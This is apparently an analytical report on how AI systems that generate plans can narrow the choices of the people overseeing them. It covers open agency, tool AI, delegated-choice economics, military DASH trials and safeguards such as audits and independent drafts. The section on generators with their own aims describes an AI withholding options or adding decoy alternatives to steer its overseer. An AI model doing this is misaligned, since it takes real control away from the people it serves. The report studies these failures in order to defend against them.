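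In Drexler's open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, and several different generative models respond with plans. Independent critics, which can also be AI systems, compare the plans and help people select one. Other AI systems then carry out the plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while separate monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler intends this for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

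The case for safety is that an open agency gets its goals from outside and writes its plans down for others to read, whereas a single agent might resist changes to its goals or hide its plans. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. He expects the structure to make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic, even if very capable models fill every role. He accepts that somebody could still build a dangerous agent outside this structure, and that preventing this may take coordination that is hard to achieve.

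Drexler largely takes coverage for granted in the open agency model, writing that producing diverse plans is "by nature a task for generative models". The evidence on language models doesn't support this as a default, since repeated requests tend to produce the same few answers. An open agency could fix this weakness by using any of the methods for generating wider option sets.

The critics are harder to deal with because the overseer sees only what they pass on, and Drexler expects the system to discard most of what the generators write. If the critics forward only five plans and prefer familiar ones, the council won't see the option of a residents' vote even if the drafts include it. Anyone measuring coverage in an open agency should therefore do so after the critics have filtered the drafts.

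### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains the result to a person, who decides what to do.

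Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He argued that such software has no overall aim and so no reason to trick anyone, although it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first.

*Tools versus agents*, a later post, describes a hypothetical in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI proposes two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Human selection works very well here because the terrible plan is easy to recognise and a good alternative is available.

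Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He quoted a short program that Karnofsky had written to sketch the idea. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and reports the one with the highest score. If a planner worked like this, coverage would not be a problem, because no option it left out would score higher than the one it reported.

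Yudkowsky objects that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that for harder problems, a planner's answer depends partly on what is "easy to invent" with its search method. In this report's terms, he was describing a source of coverage bias.

A route planner can limit the loss from the routes it skips. Some search methods guarantee that the chosen route's travel time, or whatever else the program measures, is at most a known multiple of the lowest possible. If the multiple is 1.2, the chosen route takes at most 20 percent longer than the fastest, however many routes the program skipped. This caps selection loss only on the quantity the program measures. A driver who would have preferred the coast road gets no such guarantee, and neither does a council that asks a language model for flood plans.

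Karnofsky's other protection, changing the settings and looking again, works well for drivers because they can see the rest of the map, but the council has no such overview of the possible flood plans.

Yudkowsky also concedes that he had made little progress in describing precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. Approval gives them at least a veto, and any further benefit depends on the alternatives they can see.

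### When the generator has aims of its own

So far, the generator has had no stake in which plan is chosen. It could have one if, for example, a company that sells flood barriers supplied the council's model, or if training gave the model goals that its developers didn't intend.

Economists have a theory for such cases. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a *principal* who delegates the choice of a project to an *agent* with different preferences. The principal can check the project the agent chooses but doesn't know which others were available. The principal therefore sets rules that limit what the agent may propose, and the agent chooses what to show the principal within those rules.

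An earlier version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), uses company mergers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a firm could propose either of two mergers, both of which would benefit society overall. If the regulator approves any beneficial merger, the firm will propose the more profitable one, even if the other would do more good. A stricter rule that also requires a benefit to consumers may lead the firm to propose the better merger. But if only the more profitable merger is possible, the stricter rule blocks it even though it would benefit society.

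The council faces the same trade-off if its generator favours construction. As before, suppose the council values higher defences at 6, buy-outs at 10 and no action at 0. If it accepts any useful plan, the generator proposes higher defences and the council gets 6. If it refuses anything worth less than 8, it gets 10 when the generator has a buy-out to propose and 0 when it doesn't. The strict rule is better on average only if a buy-out is available more than 60 percent of the time. With four independent drafts, one is available 34 percent of the time, and it takes nine drafts to pass 60 percent.

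Armstrong and Vickers prove that whenever the agent sometimes has a choice, the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the principal. Under fairly general conditions, the rule should also become stricter as the agent gets more projects to choose from. In one version of the model, a project's value to the principal lies between −1 and 1, and its value to the agent, $u$, lies between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, the two are unrelated, and the principal doesn't care about the agent's payoff. If the agent has $\mu$ projects on average, and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the principal should accept a project only if it is worth at least

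$$r(u) = \frac{\mu u}{4 + \mu u}$$

For the project the agent would like best ($u = 1$), the minimum is 0.33 when the agent has two projects on average, 0.71 when it has ten and 0.93 when it has fifty. Since a language model can draft fifty plans quickly, an overseer who suspects it of having aims should set a high standard for the plans it seems to favour. However, the formula requires knowing how much the generator favours each plan, and perhaps nobody knows this for an AI system.

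*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) gives a rule that works without this information. The principal sets a suitable minimum value and accepts any proposal that meets it. On average, the principal gets at least half of what they would get by examining the same number of candidates themselves, however badly the two sides' interests conflict. The principal does have to know how many candidates the agent examines and how their values are distributed.

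The guarantee assumes that the agent's candidates come from the same distribution as the ones the principal would have examined. If the generator never drafts a buy-out, the best plan it can offer is worth 6, and the rule guarantees only half of that. The rule limits the harm from a generator that picks selfishly among its drafts, but it doesn't make up for plans missing from them.

Strict rules also require the overseer to keep enforcing them when an agent reports that it has no acceptable option. The overseer will be tempted to relax the standard, and an agent that expects this has less reason to comply. For example, a council with winter approaching would find it hard to keep rejecting options that fall short of its standard.

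Asking for several proposals does not solve the problem either, unless the principal knows how many projects exist and can inspect them all. Armstrong and Vickers point out that an agent can usually hold some projects back, or add an artificial alternative slightly worse than its favourite. A list of five plans from a generator with its own aims may therefore give the council little more choice than a single proposal.

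### Adding more generators

An overseer can also make generators compete. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) analyses a principal who picks the best of several agents' proposals. If the agents know one another's options, the one with the best option must offer something at least as good as its strongest rival could, so the principal is guaranteed roughly the second-best agent's best option.

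Competition helps most when the agents are similar in skill and each has good options. Suppose two generators both favour construction and only one has found a buy-out. That generator can win by matching the other's best plan, higher defences, so competition assures the council of only 6 points, not 10. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also show that competition can fail badly when agents don't know one another's options. If the agents differ, or their interests are unfavourably linked to the principal's, it can be stable for all of them to propose whichever of their options are worst for the principal.

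Generators without aims don't deliberately withhold options, but they may all have the same gaps. If each of three generators omits a certain kind of plan on half of all questions, and the omissions are independent, all three omit it on one question in eight. But if none of them can produce it on 40 percent of questions, and each independently omits it one time in six on the rest, all three omit it on about 40 percent of questions, even though each still omits it half the time. Adding a hundred more generators with the same gap wouldn't bring that below 40 percent.

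In the newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues used, the models' omissions seem to overlap more than chance would predict. If the omissions were independent, five models that each covered about half of the human arguments would together have covered about 97 percent, but they covered 74 percent. Some arguments may just be hard for anyone to think of, so this doesn't prove that the models share a defect. Either way, a second model is worth having, but a source with different experience, such as the tenants, is more likely to fill the remaining gaps.

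### Military courses of action

The US Air Force's DASH experiments provide the most detailed public figures on AI-generated plans. In DASH 2, human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, though some of their plans wouldn't have worked. The Air Force's own article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

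DASH 3, the later contest between AI tools and human planners, was unequal in other ways besides its unfamiliar problems and reformatted data. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

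Coverage matters more when a commander simply picks from the AI's list than when staff rework a draft, because staff can add what the draft lacks if they have time. An American lieutenant who took part told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The published results report speed and validity but not coverage. The Air Force could probably calculate coverage from existing records, because people and machines worked on the same kinds of problems. Evaluators would count how many of the valid human plans had a counterpart among the machine's plans for the same problem. If half had no counterpart, the 97 percent validity of the best tool in DASH 3 would be much less reassuring.

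Measuring only what is easy to count has misled armed forces before. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares this risk with the use of enemy body counts to track progress in the Vietnam War. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts were a poor measure of the enemy's determination. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, cites a study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

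Talbert uses the term *triage trap* for the loss of alternatives before a commander sees them, and mainly blames institutions for it. When an organisation rewards speed, its staff come to treat human judgement as a bottleneck, and discussion ends once someone says "The AI already checked that".

The argument is plausible, but the essay has little direct evidence of how often this happens. One of its two main examples, the Patriot shootdowns, was a case of automation bias. The other is press reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, which Talbert describes as politically contested.

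Current US policy doesn't address the problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets or courses of action. They want the directive to name an accountable person for each engagement and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target. Such a review could catch a wrong target, but a reviewer who looks only at generated targets won't find the alternatives the system left out.

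Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, conclude that approval at the end comes too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human few real choices. But approving every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start. In their Breaking Defense article, they explain that the system would translate intent into constraints and weights that continuously strengthen some kinds of behaviour and weaken others.

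This would help if the commander knows in advance what matters. An instruction to include at least one option without a strike would directly widen the list. But weights can only adjust options that the system produces, and commanders may discover what they want only by looking at alternatives. The proposal is still a concept, and its article reports no trial. It would work best if military doctrine also included a duty to present competing options, as Talbert wants.

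### Feeling in control

An experiment on drones shows why it can be misleading to check on oversight by asking overseers whether they feel in control, even though asking is easy.

In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery. The screen then showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the person had seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, people could select all six actions or only four, two or one, with the others greyed out as not recommended by the AI. In the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable.

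People with one selectable action made the most accurate decisions of any group, because they could fail only by not responding in time. They also felt the least autonomous. The table shows average autonomy on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's statistical model.

| Selectable actions | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
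| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

Averaged over the experiment, people with two actions to choose from felt about as autonomous as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could therefore keep users content with "pseudo-choices" that make little practical difference. A council choosing among three flood wall designs might also feel in control.

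In the last round, every action led to a crash by design. People with six actions could not affect whether the drone survived, yet their average rating fell only from 5.05 to 4.79. The comparison is imperfect because they may have been rating the whole session and not just that round. But it suggests that one decision without any good option has little effect on how much control people feel they have.

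The participants could also see which actions the AI had ruled out. When a generator leaves a plan off a list, the list doesn't show that anything is missing, so people would probably feel less restricted than these participants did.

Among people who had at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous chose correctly more often, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. A sense of autonomy may improve decisions, or success may have made people feel more autonomous, since they answered the questions after learning whether they had saved the drone.

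The experiment provides less evidence about control over goals, since everybody wanted the same thing and one action was right. To test that kind of control, researchers could give overseers different goals and the same generator, then check whether the outcomes differ with the goals. If councils that want walls and councils that want buy-outs all end up with walls, then regardless of what they report in a questionnaire, the generator has more control over the outcome than they do.

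### Procedural safeguards

Overseers often miss omissions and seldom write in their own answers, so any safeguard that relies on them to notice a gap without help is weak. Five procedures could help, though each has a drawback and a likely way to fail.

The overseer can draft a few plans before seeing the generator's list. This keeps the list from influencing those plans, and any draft missing from the list is direct evidence of a gap. Talbert suggests a milder version, in which analysts see the AI's recommendation but record their own judgement before seeing its confidence score. That may reduce undue trust, but the recommendation has already narrowed their thinking.

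At the DASH 2 rate of 16 minutes for three plans, people would have time to write their own first for a planned strike or a flood scheme, but not for missile defence. If the practice fails, it will probably be because staff write down the plan they expect the AI to produce. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people who regularly defer to AI may lose the ability to assess complex situations themselves, which would make their own lists worse over time.

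Talbert notes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve. Software should make refusing a whole set and getting another as easy as approving an option. In the flood example, a council whose best option is higher defences has a 34 percent chance of getting a buy-out from four more independent drafts. A buy-out would be worth 4 points more, so the expected gain is about 1.4 points, and another round is worthwhile if the delay loses less than that.

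The council can't do this calculation without knowing that buy-outs exist, so it will probably reject too rarely. It may also reject repeatedly without benefit if the generator never proposes what the council wants. One remedy is to make a second request automatic for important decisions, so that nobody has to justify asking.

A second, independent source of options could be another model, which costs little to run, though somebody has to read its proposals. Hajiaghayi and colleagues include such an *examination cost* in their theory, because a principal who checks every candidate may use more effort than the better choice is worth. The likely failure is that both models omit the same options. Engineers or residents cost more but are less likely to omit those options, provided they work without seeing the first model's list.

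Storing discarded candidates is cheap, and it lets an overseer check later whether the critics removed something useful. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras for a team playing the enemy. The system gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side exit. When another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The recording made this possible, but nobody looked at it until the other sensor gave them a reason to.

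An organisation should check the discarded plans without waiting for clues. Reading all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours, which is impractical. A random sample of 60 would take one hour, and it has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of any kind of plan that makes up 5 percent of the discards. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who reads the rejected plans that the critics ranked highest will see plans much like those on the list. Even a complete archive contains only what the generator wrote, so sampling can't reveal plans it never produced.

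**Auditing coverage.** Only an audit against independently collected positions can show that a generator regularly omits a kind of plan. It is also the most expensive of the five, because it needs panels of people and many test questions, and must be repeated whenever the model or prompt changes. One council could hardly afford this, but cities that use the same model could share the cost.

An audit also measures averages, so a generator with a good score may still omit the best plan for a particular flood. If suppliers win contracts on their coverage scores, the scores could become misleading, as the body count did, because suppliers could build generators that mention every approach on the test but develop only one properly. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the test questions private.

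These procedures take time, and Talbert accepts that some are impractical when a decision must be made within seconds. He would reserve them for decisions with irreversible consequences. A council can choose next year's sandbag supplier from the model's list, but before it builds a wall that will stand for eighty years, it has time to spend an afternoon writing its own options, meet with the tenants, and look through the options the software discarded.
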